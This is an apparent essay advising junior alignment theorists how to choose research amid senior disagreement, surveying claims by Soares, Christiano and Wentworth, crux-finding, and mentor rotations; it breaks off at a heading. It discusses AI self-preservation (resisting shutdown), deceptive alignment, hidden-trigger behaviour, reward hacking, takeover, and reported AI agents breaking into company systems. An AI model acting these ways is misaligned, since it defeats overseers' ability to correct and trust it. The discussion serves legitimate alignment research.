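# Research strategies for junior alignment theorists when senior researchers disagree about the hard part

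## What senior alignment theorists say the hard part is

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers intend, and that continue to do so once they are more capable than the people who oversee them. Developers train a modern system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. An algorithm adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until the network's outputs score well on many tasks. A network that scores well may have learned the goal its developers intended, or a different goal that produced the same scores in training, and the difference shows only in situations that training did not cover. "We are not very good at directing the AI systems we create," the theorist Paul Christiano told reporters in October 2026, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

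Most alignment work is empirical, meaning that researchers train models, test them and try to fix what goes wrong. Alignment theory uses definitions, proofs and arguments. Richard Ngo (2023) describes it in *AGI safety career advice* as the search for formal frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI. A theorist might try to define what it means for a system to have a goal, or to prove that a certain kind of training cannot rule out a hidden goal. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its Alignment Project research agenda that it hopes learning theory, one branch of this work, will produce impossibility results, new algorithms and indicators that predict failure.

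Senior theorists disagree about which problem a theorist should work on, and they often express the disagreement through hard-part claims. A hard-part claim is that one identifiable difficulty decides whether alignment succeeds, so work that avoids it does not help much. Such a claim normally belongs to a worldview, a connected set of beliefs about how advanced AI will arise, how it could fail and what would prevent the failure. It also tends to have a lineage, meaning a senior theorist and the students and collaborators who share that person's account of the problem and way of working. A lineage can be tiny; the *Natural abstractions* entry in an online survey of the field estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the direction pursued by John Wentworth, one of the four theorists below.

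### Why a theorist may wait years for an answer

The systems that matter most to these arguments do not exist yet. Evan Hubinger (2025) writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, that most current language models are pretty well aligned but that he is still very worried about future ones. These opinions are compatible, so years of reassuring results from current models could leave the theoretical dispute unresolved.

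Researchers also lack a score for measuring progress on the hard problems. According to a 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) have public benchmarks, but people have trouble judging the work at all on problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

Mathematics provides only a partial check. A proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but even a correct proof doesn't show that the definitions capture the right concept. Wentworth gave an example in a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. To assess how modular a neural network is, researchers mostly use measures from graph theory that he considers a hack. He expects theorems about the wrong notion of modularity to assume a lot and prove little.

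The timescales theorists report are correspondingly long. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares guessed that the fundamental theory he most approved of would take a century at the previous decade's rate of progress. He said early breakthroughs, or having fifty people working on it instead of a handful, might shorten that.

Some alignment research gets faster feedback. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and returned in 2026 to run it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) sees a significant probability that if ARC's current bet fails, its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC's blog also announces a public contest to improve its estimation algorithms on simple networks with random weights, which provides something close to a score. This feedback shows whether a method works, but it can still take years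 to learn whether the method was what alignment needed.

### Capabilities that generalise further than alignment

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) describes what he considers the hard part. He expects that some AI system will eventually perform well far outside its training conditions, and will master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in each. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's good behaviour will not carry over along with its abilities.

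His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favored traits that spread genes, and it gave human ancestors appetites for food and sex, which served that end well enough at the time. When humans became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their aim. They kept pursuing food and sex, and invented contraception so they could have sex without reproducing.

The argument behind the analogy has two steps. First, many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons share a simple logical structure. If developers push a system far enough, it will therefore become generally competent, but it could use that competence for many different goals, and no comparable pressure steers it towards the ones its developers want. Second, once a system reasons well about consequences, it has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever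 its goal is, since it cannot achieve the goal while switched off. Even if a team has trained the system to accept being switched off, Soares expects this reason to override the training.

Soares surveyed other people's plans and judged them by whether they address this problem. He argued that training models to be truthful assumes the problem is already solved, because nobody knows how to keep a system aimed at truth, or at anything else, through the sharp left turn. In his view, Eric Drexler's plan to split AI into many narrow services tries to avoid the problem, while Wentworth's research at least tries to solve it. Soares warned that his imaginary dialogues with these people probably misrepresent them, and he called a solution to the problem necessary but not sufficient.

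Soares's case relies heavily on the example of natural selection. He acknowledges the objection that human developers have some foresight and selection had none, but leaves it for another time. His case is also hard to test. He said in advance that a language model's skill at answering moral questions would be little evidence either way. He also conceded that sceptics may well stay sceptical until it is too late, since he had already seen most of the early warning he expected to get. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that systems passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might too, though he could not say which thresholds.

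His advice has changed since. In 2022 he thought the problem was about as hard as other sciences that people have mastered, said he was pessimistic because so few people were working on it, and hoped that newcomers would attack it directly. By August 2025 he had co-authored a MIRI statement, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods and calls for an aggressive policy response. *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes*, an interview in Exame (22 September 2026), describes his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky as the point at which he gave up on the technical route. He now wants the United States and China to track advanced chips the way states track fissile material. His diagnosis looks much the same as before, but a junior theorist who adopts it takes on a technical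 problem even though the diagnosis's best-known proponent no longer sees that work as the way out.

### Networks that nobody can explain

Christiano's claim began with a question about honesty. In 2021, he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to truthfully report information held somewhere in its network. Suppose a model guards a building and has detected that an intruder taped a photograph over the camera, but the human supervisors see an ordinary corridor. Training the model to give answers that look right to the supervisors could produce a model that reports what it has detected, or one that predicts what a supervisor would believe and reports that instead. Both would give the same answers in every case the supervisors can check for themselves.

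ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, whatever kind of model training produces. Jacob Hilton's talk on ARC's work, *Low probability estimation* (2025), gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing before then will not expose it. Testing can also miss failures simply because they are rare. Suppose a model fails once in a billion runs. A million test runs will almost certainly find no failures, but a change in conditions could then make them common. ARC therefore wants to estimate the risk from the network's internals. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan, which is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

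By August 2026 Christiano was describing the hard part more broadly, writing that the root of the problem is that neural networks are incomprehensible. He can measure how often a current model solves maths problems, but he cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works. People who do not know why a network succeeds cannot tell which changes in its inputs would make it fail. ARC therefore bets that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to behave that way. Christiano thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

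Soares objects to the older form of this programme, which tries to elicit what a system knows. He argues that the system's concepts may change abruptly at the sharp left turn, so a tool that read them well before then could fail just when people need it.

Christiano himself raises a more awkward objection for anyone choosing a research direction. He puts only a 20–30% chance on existing methods breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. In a comment on the post, he defines "breaking down" as nobody being able to use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that takeover happens anyway because developers apply them badly, and he counts this among the main arguments against a project like ARC. His claim about the hard part is therefore conditional, and decisive in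 perhaps a quarter of the futures he considers. Rob Wiblin, introducing Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes ARC's work as a theoretical backup plan, which is consistent with that estimate. Christiano is also worried about the main plan. According to the notes to Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

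### Missing concepts

Wentworth thinks alignment researchers lack the words to describe what they study. His usual example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds sugar by tracking whether the concentration around it is rising. The cell keeps swimming if it is, and otherwise tumbles and swims off in a random direction. Biologists say that the cell gathers information and pursues goals. But their actual models, as he points out in the AXRP interview, are systems of equations for molecules, and nobody knows how to derive the goal from those equations. Neural networks present the same difficulty on a larger scale.

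Wentworth's second case is financial markets. Standard theorems suggest that a system from which nobody can extract free money must act as if it maximised a single utility function, a fixed ranking of outcomes. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, yet they have no such function, because the trades a market will accept depend on how its traders came to hold their current assets. The theorems rely on an implicit assumption that this history does not matter. Wentworth concludes that real agents show where the mathematics of ideal agents is wrong, and that concepts like goal, agent and world model will have to be worked out together, as force, mass and acceleration were for Newton.

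John Wentworth works mostly on abstraction, because most plans that are not doomed for other reasons seem to him to get stuck on it. In a box of gas, for example, collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules so fast that soon only the energy, the number of particles and the volume are useful for prediction. This is a fact about the gas, so it holds for a human observer, an alien or a superintelligence. If many concepts are natural in this sense, an AI will probably use them too, and people could learn to find them inside it. Wentworth's plan, described in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is to understand agency and abstraction well enough for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks) to work reliably, then look among the AI's concepts for a good target and redirect its search towards that target. He gets feedback by checking the mathematics against ordinary physical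 systems.

The plan has changed little over several years, though the focus of the work has shifted. In 2023 and 2024 Wentworth and his collaborators concentrated on natural latents. A natural latent is a summary that can be estimated from many different parts of a system and that accounts for whatever those parts reveal about each other. A gas's temperature, for example, can be estimated from any small portion of the gas. At the end of 2025 Wentworth wrote that the main task was now to find the next "foothold", and that he did not know what it would look like. One commenter on the update doubts that the approach reaches human values, because love and humour may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours. In 2022 Soares praised the aim but did not believe the key hypothesis.

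### Minds that are large and alien

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on the problem, argues in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* that alignment is exceptionally hard because minds are big, their parts depend on each other, and much about them is alien to anything people know how to think about. He thinks a researcher who keeps to tidy mathematical or experimental questions will miss most of this. His example is someone who studies a chess program for a long time before realizing it is too simple to be relevant. He says that person should consider the sweeping conclusion that nothing short of a mind will teach them much about minds. He also thinks basic questions, such as what values are, have received almost no serious investigation.

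Replying to a reader, he compared the field to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon. He likened most current alignment research to sketching the moon with the naked eye, and most of the mathematical theory of agents to mathematicians amusing themselves, which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. He said the field needs some other kind of work, which nobody, including him, has identified.

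Benson-Tilsen says he offers the advice without evidence or justification. When a commenter proposed that he debate a theorist such as Wentworth, he replied that he was unsure they disagreed, since his position was basically a guess about method. He also ranks technical alignment work below stopping research that makes AI more capable and finding ways to raise human intelligence. Soares has turned to politics, so two of these four theorists would now put something else ahead of technical alignment work.

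### The view that argument will not find it

Other researchers think there may be no single hard part, or at least none that a newcomer can find by thinking. Ngo told people entering the field in 2023 to find the best mentor they could, look for work with fast feedback, and work with neural networks regularly even if they preferred theory. He said juniors should assume that conceptual research is useless until it ends in code or a proof, and should expect to do that last step themselves. He made a partial exception for threat modelling, the study of how AI could cause a catastrophe. He thought high-level thinking might suit a senior researcher with years of hands-on intuition, but could not be a junior's plan.

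Ngo meant this as advice about how to learn, not as a dismissal of theory. He put alignment theory among his three most promising categories of research because a few principles often explain a whole science, as variation in finches' beaks did for biology. But he was not optimistic that any particular direction would work out. Of the programmes above, he admired Christiano's and thought newcomers overrated Wentworth's.

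Other researchers come closer to denying that alignment has a single, fixed hard part. Stuart Armstrong had worked for years on how an AI's goals should extend to new situations. In an email that Soares reproduces, he concluded that philosophy and mathematics had done what they could on that problem for now, and that the next theoretical insights would come from practical experiments. Hubinger uses a graph from Chris Olah that spreads probability across a range of difficulty levels for alignment. Anyone who thinks of difficulty this way has less reason to devote a career to one obstacle.

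Theorists who focus on the hard part reply that fast feedback may measure the wrong thing. Soares imagines a team whose systems accept shutdown and answer moral questions well in every test until the sharp left turn. Christiano instead points to July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. He doubts that anything conceptually new separates such a model from one that would try to take over a government. If he is right, researchers have already seen the relevant failure, and watching for more examples is unlikely to suggest a fix.

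A junior theorist has to choose what to work on before anyone can settle the disagreement about the hard part, and there are four main ways to choose. In a rotation, the theorist works for a short, fixed period under one mentor, then for another under a mentor from a different lineage. A theorist can instead look for shared problems, whose solutions would be useful under several worldviews. In a lineage test, the theorist picks one claim about the hard part and does a piece of work whose result should make that claim more or less believable. In a tracked bet, the theorist commits to a single direction, with written reasons, dated checkpoints and conditions for leaving.

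## Working out what a disagreement is about

Two theorists who name different hard parts may be answering different questions. They may have different systems in mind, or one may be describing a future that the other thinks unlikely. They may also agree on the facts but disagree about how much an experiment could ever show. A junior theorist who picks a strategy before finding out which of these explains the disagreement can waste a year, for instance by designing a test to decide between two claims that are both true.

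A junior researcher can work out what a disagreement is about by looking for a crux, a belief that would change a person's position if it changed. People argue at length about beliefs that are not cruxes, which usually becomes clear when they are asked whether they would work on something else if they turned out to be wrong. Rohin Shah, a long-standing alignment researcher, more or less answered this question in a comment under Soares's 2022 survey of other people's plans. He agreed that the plans he favours do little about a sharp left turn, and explained that he favours them because he doesn't expect one. He therefore cares a lot about whether a sharp left turn is likely, which makes its likelihood a crux for him.

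### Five entries for each claim

Cruxes are easier to find if the theorist first rewrites every claim about the hard part under the same five headings: the system the claim concerns, what goes wrong, the assumption the argument depends on, what would count as progress, and what the claim's holder says would change their mind. Here are three of the claims in this form, labelled A, B and C.

| | A: Soares | B: Christiano | C: Wentworth |
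|---|---|---|---|
| System | An AI that works well far outside its training | A neural network trained much as today's are | Any system that models its surroundings, from a cell to a network |
| What goes wrong | Its abilities carry over to new domains and its good behaviour does not | It fails on inputs that nobody could foresee, because nobody knows why it worked | People cannot tell which internal structure stands for what, so they cannot aim the system at a target |
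| Carrying assumption | Many tasks teach the same general competence, and nothing comparable teaches the intended goal | Testing cannot stand in for an explanation | Different minds converge on many of the same concepts |
| Progress | Keeping a very capable system pointed at any one chosen goal, even making diamonds | A method that estimates failures from a network's internals and survives attempts to break it | Theorems about shared concepts that also hold up in many existing systems |
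| Would change their mind | A technical understanding of intelligence, or perhaps systems passing certain thresholds without a sharp left turn | A good argument that plans will fail in some way no concrete story can capture | Failing to find a common pattern when trying to formalise an obstacle that seemed to recur |

The first entry is often less trivial than it looks. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares has in mind a system that can reshape the world the way humans do and chimpanzees don't, so a result about a chatbot may not apply to it. In his 2022 comments, Christiano started from networks trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that developers use now, because he thought its problems were the most likely to occur.

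A researcher can find the assumption an argument depends on by removing its premises one at a time and checking whether the conclusion still follows. This can be technical research in its own right. *Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay on why the field should examine its foundations, points to Stuart Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. Armstrong examined ambitious value learning, a programme for having an AI work out what people value, and his result suggested that one of its key assumptions might be false.

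The last entry should come from the words of the person who holds the view, and it should include a date. Soares's entry has no thresholds. His claim could still be true, but anyone hoping to test it should know this before they start.

Filling in the form from memory is risky, as Soares's survey shows. Several of the people in its imaginary dialogues corrected him in the comments. Wentworth said that what Soares described as his main project had only come up once in conversation. Another, who had led the writing of an appendix on truthful AI, said that truthfulness was never meant as a plan for the central problems. Ngo objected to a line in which his imaginary self couldn't see why Soares was worried. He said he understood the worry but was puzzled by Soares's confidence. Soares knew these colleagues, so a newcomer should expect to make worse mistakes, and should show the completed form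 to its subject or to one of that person's students.

### Four kinds of disagreement

With the forms side by side, the theorist can see where two claims differ. If they differ over the system or over what goes wrong, the two researchers are probably using one name for different problems. If they differ over the carrying assumption, the researchers usually disagree about predictions. If they differ over what counts as progress or what would change someone's mind, the researchers hold different standards of evidence. Sometimes all five entries roughly match and the researchers still recommend different work, in which case they probably disagree about what is neglected. Real disputes are often mixtures, but one kind of disagreement tends to dominate, and each kind favours a different strategy.

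The word "alignment" causes much of the confusion over names. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* tries to list the cruxes between MIRI and less pessimistic researchers. Some people who call alignment nearly impossible mean that nobody can specify the values of all humanity. The post's author thinks early developers will instead want an AI that follows instructions and accepts correction, which the author considers a much easier target. A commenter replied that this removes one difficulty but leaves a worse one, building something capable enough to help people enormously without destroying nearly everything they value. The commenter later realised they didn't know whether the author meant instruction-following to solve that problem too. The author did, and they discussed having a phone call.

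Two people with different problems in mind can both be right, so no experiment will decide between them. It is better to look for problems they share, because a result they both need stays useful whichever difficulty turns out to matter more.

Shah and Soares do predict different things. Much of the argument between people like them is about whether an AI's good behaviour or its abilities will carry over further to new situations. *Sharp left turn discourse* gives the optimistic case that a robust motivation to be obedient can guide an AI's actions in a wide variety of situations. Pessimists question whether the AI has that motivation in the first place. Others dispute the analogy with evolution. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that evolution's sharp left turn happened for reasons specific to evolution, so it is a poor guide to what training will do.

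Researchers can also make very different predictions even when they agree that each claim in an argument is likely, because small differences in confidence compound. One commenter on the *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* post thinks that many alignment researchers would give more than 80% to some or most of the claims behind MIRI's view of advanced AI, while people at MIRI give more than 95% to all of them. If there were five such claims and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33% at 80% each and about 77% at 95% each.

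This kind of disagreement calls for a lineage test, because the result could favour one side. The prediction must concern something people can observe while there is still time to act on it. If the two sides differ only about systems nobody has built yet, the theorist needs to find an earlier consequence on which they also differ.

Working out what a disagreement is about is harder when people don't agree on how much an observation would tell them. *Disagreements about Alignment* describes a spectrum. At one end are researchers who think that aligning today's weaker systems shows how to align human-level ones. At the other are those who think success with weaker systems is no evidence about stronger ones. Most people fall somewhere between, and the essay considers this disagreement perhaps the biggest barrier to sorting out the field's foundations. An engineer can stop worrying about the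 assumptions behind a bridge once it stands, but an alignment researcher may have no chance to test a method on the systems it is meant for before relying on it, and so has to examine the assumptions directly. The essay calls this "steering", and calls making progress within an accepted framework "rowing".

A lineage test is little help when people have different standards of evidence, since they would interpret the same result differently. A rotation makes more sense in that case, because much of a standard of evidence is hard to write down. A junior can see it in which results excite a mentor and which objections the mentor dismisses. They should learn more about someone's standard by working to it for a few months than by reading that person's arguments for it.

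Disagreements about which problems are neglected are the easiest to mistake for another kind of disagreement. Soares wrote his survey to argue that hardly anyone was working on the problem he considered central. Ngo gave Soares's view of that problem only about a 20% chance of being right, but agreed that more people should aim directly at the worlds where alignment is hard. Armstrong thought there had been almost no decent research on his own problem, how to extend an AI's goals. A junior theorist could accept every technical claim these researchers make and still not know where one more person would do the most good.

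Which direction a theorist should choose depends on what other people are working on and what the theorist is good at, and both change over time. A tracked bet fits this situation. The theorist commits to the neglected direction, writes down that neglect was the reason, and plans to leave once enough other people are working on it.

### Christiano, Soares and Wentworth on being concrete

In his reply to Soares's survey, Christiano began with how to make progress on the hard part rather than with a defense of his own research, so the disagreement is easy to misread. He said the way forward, in alignment as elsewhere, was to find the hardest concrete difficulties that people can understand and try to make progress on those. Soares seemed to him to be relying on an intuition about the hard part that had not yet been tested much against reality or formal reasoning. Christiano did not find it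 helpful to talk about a point at which an AI's abilities take off until somebody said what it looked like and why particular approaches would fail there.

He said ARC's researchers instead wrote down specific ways a system's abilities might carry over far beyond its training. A system might have a causal model of the world that held up everywhere, reason through longer chains of valid deductions, or keep learning by trial and error after release. For each, they asked whether a given alignment method would carry over too, and they added any gap to a list of problems.

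Christiano also listed what he and Soares might be disagreeing about. Soares might think one of Christiano's examples was worse than Christiano thought it was, or have other examples in mind. He might have no example but still have grounds to expect trouble. Or he might see a long list of problems that someone would have to solve, with no single fatal flaw. A junior researcher can use this list for almost any technical dispute, since each possibility leads to a different next question. Christiano also granted that Soares could fairly call ARC's hopes too vague to engage with.

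Wentworth objected that Christiano's method assumes that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem is not itself the hard part, though he called this summary uncharitable. When similar obstacles keep turning up in different plans, he argued, researchers should treat this as evidence that the obstacle matters, even before they can formalise it, and mostly ignore plans that don't address it. He compared refusing to do so to saying we have no idea whether an updated vaccine works until a phase 3 trial has reported.

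Part of this was a misunderstanding about the word "concrete". Christiano explained that he meant being able to give examples of a difficulty, show which step of a plan it breaks, and change one's mind if the examples turn out wrong. He didn't mean "formalised". He was happy to generalise from a pattern of failures, but didn't think the idea of a sharp left turn was based on one. He said the alignment plans he had looked at failed for more basic reasons, and he had never seen one get past those and then fail for a mysterious further reason. Wentworth replied that he basically accepted this, but elsewhere in the thread he said that Christiano's approach discarded a whole class of useful evidence.

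Christiano thought his real disagreement with Soares and Yudkowsky was about what kind of concreteness is possible or desirable in this field. He didn't accept another reader's suggestion that he wants concrete problems while they want concrete solutions. He thought they were vague about everything, and he guessed they would say that he was concrete about the parts that don't matter and kept pushing the difficulty into the parts where he was still vague.

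I would put this down mostly as a difference in standards of evidence, with a difference in predictions underneath.

Another success on ARC's list would probably not have changed Soares's mind, because he doubted that the list contained the real problem, and more argument from Soares would not have changed Christiano's without an example. A junior theorist who wants to judge between them has to try both ways of working, and can start by asking whether there is an example of the sharp left turn that ARC's researchers could add to their list.

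### Christiano and Alfour on feedback loops

In December 2022 Christiano had a long discussion on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour thought alignment was hard partly because researchers struggle to get feedback on their progress. He argued that the central concepts are abstract, and that people are bad at breaking such concepts into manageable pieces without plenty of numbers to guide them. He compared alignment in this respect to psychology, sociology and philosophy.

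Christiano disagreed that feedback loops are hard to build. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the developers did not want) in the laboratory in advance and measure whether their fixes worked. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own aims later. He thought there was a better than even chance that people could study this problem beforehand, if it arises at all. He added that most approaches come with their own tests. For example, supporters of a plan that depends on understanding a model's internals can check now whether they understand the internals of models that are not yet dangerous.

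Alfour replied that he did not expect good behaviour in familiar settings to carry over to real life. Christiano kept asking what exactly would change, rather than putting the disagreement down to different standards of evidence. Alfour suggested that an AI might start to represent information in a new way, so that the tools people use to read it would stop working. Christiano asked whether this happens often, in which case researchers can already study it, or only once, in which case he wanted to know why and when.

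Alfour then offered a thought experiment:

1. An AI makes plans, and human supervisors with an AI assistant can judge those plans up to a day ahead.
2. The planning AI learns to avoid plans that look bad within that time.
3. It gains a new capability and can now plan years ahead.
4. It proposes a plan that ends badly in the long run, and the supervisors approve it.

Christiano said the third step was magic because it left out how the planner gained its new ability, though he did not call the account wrong. In the set-up he had in mind, the supervisors' assistant learns from all the same data as the planner, so whatever teaches the planner to look further ahead could also teach the assistant.

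This pushed Alfour to his real worry, which was that a model that uses tools, keeps notes and acts in the world gradually becomes part of something larger that may go wrong even if the model itself is aligned. Christiano agreed that this was possible in principle. He said a model with only pencil and paper could end up disempowering everyone without representing that fact anywhere inside itself. He also broadly agreed that the usual technical methods would not help much with this risk. But he thought it was mostly a problem for later, which aligned AI systems would be better placed to solve. He compared it to people before the invention of writing worrying about how writing would change human values; they would have had a long time to deal with it. Alfour thought the change could come very quickly. They agreed that this was probably the main crux, but ran out of time to pursue it.

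Christiano and Alfour differed in the first row of the five-entry form. Christiano's system was a trained model, and Alfour's was the model together with everything it uses. The question of whether feedback loops are hard to build therefore has two answers. Christiano made a good case for the trained model but did not propose a comparable test for the larger system. The same ambiguity had appeared earlier, when Christiano predicted that 5–50% of investment in AI would go to alignment and Alfour predicted 1–5%. Christiano suspected that Alfour would say much of the spending wasn't real alignment, and Alfour confirmed that this was what he meant.

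### Two exercises

A theorist working alone can practise finding cruxes by writing a threat model (an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe) without consulting any sources. The places where the writer gets stuck mark assumptions they have been taking on trust. The aim is to be able to explain the whole mechanism to an intelligent person outside the field.

The other exercise is to learn to predict one senior researcher's answers. The theorist chooses someone with a lot of public writing, spends perhaps five hours a week reading it closely, and keeps a list of open questions. To check progress, the theorist can take a question the researcher has already answered and write down the expected answer, and the reasons for it, before reading the researcher's own.

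The person who suggested both exercises had talked one to one with roughly 75 fellows in AI safety and governance programmes, more of them in governance than in technical work, and believed that a large share of such fellows could do neither exercise. This is the impression of one person, who also granted that many researchers develop their best intuitions by doing research, not before it. So junior researchers should probably spend some hours each week on the exercises alongside a project, rather than delay the project to do them.

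Threat models most often go wrong when the writer reaches the difficult step, writes "sharp left turn" or "deceptive alignment", and doesn't notice that the phrase has replaced a mechanism. Christiano's question to Alfour about the third step is a good check for this. A threat model can also be clear but too general. Someone replying to the proposal offered one that amounts to saying that if people build things that are smarter than any human, pursue goals, learn from experience and can be copied cheaply, humans will lose control. This is easy to explain and may be true, but it assumes that nobody can control anything much smarter than themselves. A theorist choosing between A, B and C needs to know what would have to be solved to make that assumption false.

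Predicting what a senior researcher will say goes wrong when the junior picks up the vocabulary without the reasoning. Anyone who predicts that Soares will say a new plan misses the hard part will usually be right, because he says it about most plans. A better test is to predict the exceptions, such as his approval of Wentworth's aim, and to score the predicted reasons separately from the predicted verdict. Even experienced people find this difficult. In 2022, Christiano suspected that he understood Soares and Yudkowsky better than virtually anyone else outside MIRI, but he still could not tell why they thought his approach would fail. Months of reading one person may also make that person's view seem obvious. Writing out the best objection to each prediction helps a little, as does repeating the exercise with someone from another lineage.

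### A theorist with 24 months of funding

Suppose a theorist has 24 months of funding and has narrowed the candidate bottlenecks to three, A, B and C from the table above. After completing the forms and exercises, the theorist has a credence of 0.40 that A is the difficulty that decides whether alignment succeeds, 0.35 that it is B, and 0.25 that it is C. These illustrative numbers are deliberately close together, because a theorist with 0.95 on one claim would have little need for a strategy for dealing with disagreement.

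Making the three credences add up to 1 simplifies the arithmetic by assuming that exactly one of the claims is right. If each number were instead the independent chance that its difficulty is real and must be solved, these illustrative figures would give that outcome a probability of only 0.45. The chance that none of the three is real would be 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.75, or about 0.29, and the chance that two or more are real would be about 0.26.

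If two of the difficulties are real, solving only one may achieve little. The claims are also probably not independent. In 2022, Wentworth described his own work as looking like a much more ambitious version of interpretability, so success on C could well help with B. If none of the three is decisive, the hard part may be something nobody has identified, as Benson-Tilsen suspects, or there may be no single hard part.

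It is safest to read each number as the probability that its difficulty is the decisive one, assuming that one of the three is. A theorist who gives that assumption a probability of 0.5 should halve all three numbers, to 0.20, 0.175 and 0.125, before comparing this work with anything outside the list. Halving them leaves their ratios unchanged, so the theorist can still use the simplified figures to help choose among A, B and C, but not to show that any of the three is worth two years.

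## Rotating among mentors

Rotations suit disputes like the one between Christiano and Soares, in which a junior theorist has to try both ways of working to judge between them. Rotations take a lot of time, and no one seems to have studied how well they work in alignment theory. The closest evidence comes from scientists' careers and from doctoral programmes in which students rotate through several research groups.

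### Three mentors in six months

The theorist with 24 months of funding and three candidate claims could spend the first six months on three two-month rotations. The mentors should come from different lineages. Two mentors at ARC might teach different skills, but both would probably start from the view that people need to explain neural networks, so the second would add little to the theorist's judgement of B.

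The order will often depend on who is available. Few people work on C, and now that Soares has turned to politics, a theorist interested in A may have to find one of his former collaborators who still works on the problem.

If the theorist can choose the order, it is reasonable to start with ARC, work with the favourite mentor second, and finish with the mentor whose claim the theorist believes least. ARC's work gives the fastest feedback of the three. The favourite comes second rather than first because someone who has already worked with their preferred mentor may not try very hard with the others. The least believed claim comes last because the final mentor's arguments will be the freshest, which gives them an advantage.

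The theorist should finish the five-entry forms and the prediction exercise before the first rotation, because both take little of a mentor's time and shorten onboarding later.

In each rotation, the theorist should attempt a result and write up the mentor's claim in a form the mentor accepts. The attempt should be small enough to succeed or fail within about five weeks. Under B, the theorist could try to improve one of ARC's estimation methods on a small random network. Under C, they could weaken one assumption of a theorem about natural latents and check whether the conclusion still holds in a simple physical system. Work under A is harder to divide into small pieces, but the theorist could try to write down one concrete mechanism for a sharp left turn that ARC's researchers would agree to add to their list.

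Most of these attempts will fail, and five weeks of failure is very weak evidence about whether the claim is true. The theorist learns more from how the mentor reacts. One mentor may respond to a counterexample by changing a definition, another may decide the example is irrelevant, and the reasons they give show what they treat as evidence.

The written account needs only two or three pages. It should cover what the mentor thinks goes wrong, the best reason to believe it, and what the mentor thinks the other lineages have missed. The first draft will probably need correcting, as Soares's survey did. The junior researcher's own doubts belong on a separate page, which the mentor does not have to accept.

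A two-month rotation might go like this:

- Weeks 1 to 3: learn the definitions and tools, agree on a problem, and give the mentor a rough draft of the account.
- Weeks 4 to 7: work on the problem, and keep notes on each obstacle and what the mentor said about it.
- The last week or two: write up the attempt, revise the account until the mentor accepts it, and record new credences with reasons.

At the end, the theorist compares the three sets of notes. They should look at how far each credence moved and which argument or observation moved it, where each attempt got stuck, and how often they correctly predicted the mentor's reaction. They should also ask how soon each lineage would find out that it was wrong. They should use a separate column to record whether the work suited them. A theorist can reasonably choose B because they are good at it, as long as they don't raise their credence in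 B for the same reason.

### What the six months cost

Three two-month rotations take about 26 weeks. If the theorist needs three weeks of onboarding each time, onboarding takes 9 of those weeks and leaves less than six weeks of work with each mentor. The three-week figure is illustrative, but it doesn't seem excessive. Fellows at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, had about a month to write a short research plan, according to MATS's *Program Overview*. Five weeks of onboarding per rotation would take 15 of the 26 weeks. Two three-month rotations with three weeks of onboarding each would take only 6, but the theorist would have to leave out one of the claims.

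Committing straight away also requires time for onboarding, so rotating loses slightly less working time by comparison. A theorist who starts on A immediately has 101 of the 104 weeks left for work. One who rotates first has 78 weeks left afterwards, plus the five or six weeks of work already done in the lineage they choose, or about 84 in total.

Suppose the value of the work is proportional to the weeks spent on the decisive difficulty. Starting on A gives a 0.40 chance of 101 useful weeks, or about 40 on average. To match that with 84 weeks, the theorist would have to choose the right claim after the rotations about 48% of the time. These numbers are illustrative and are based on the assumption that one of the three claims is right.

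Nobody has measured whether rotations improve a theorist's judgement at all, so even the seemingly modest rise from 40% to 48% in six months may not happen. A theorist who simply believes the last mentor could do worse than 40%. Longer onboarding barely changes the 48% target, but it leaves less time to learn anything that would help reach it. The calculation also ignores the contacts a theorist makes and what they learn about their own strengths, which might be worth the six months by themselves.

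### Evidence from scientists' careers

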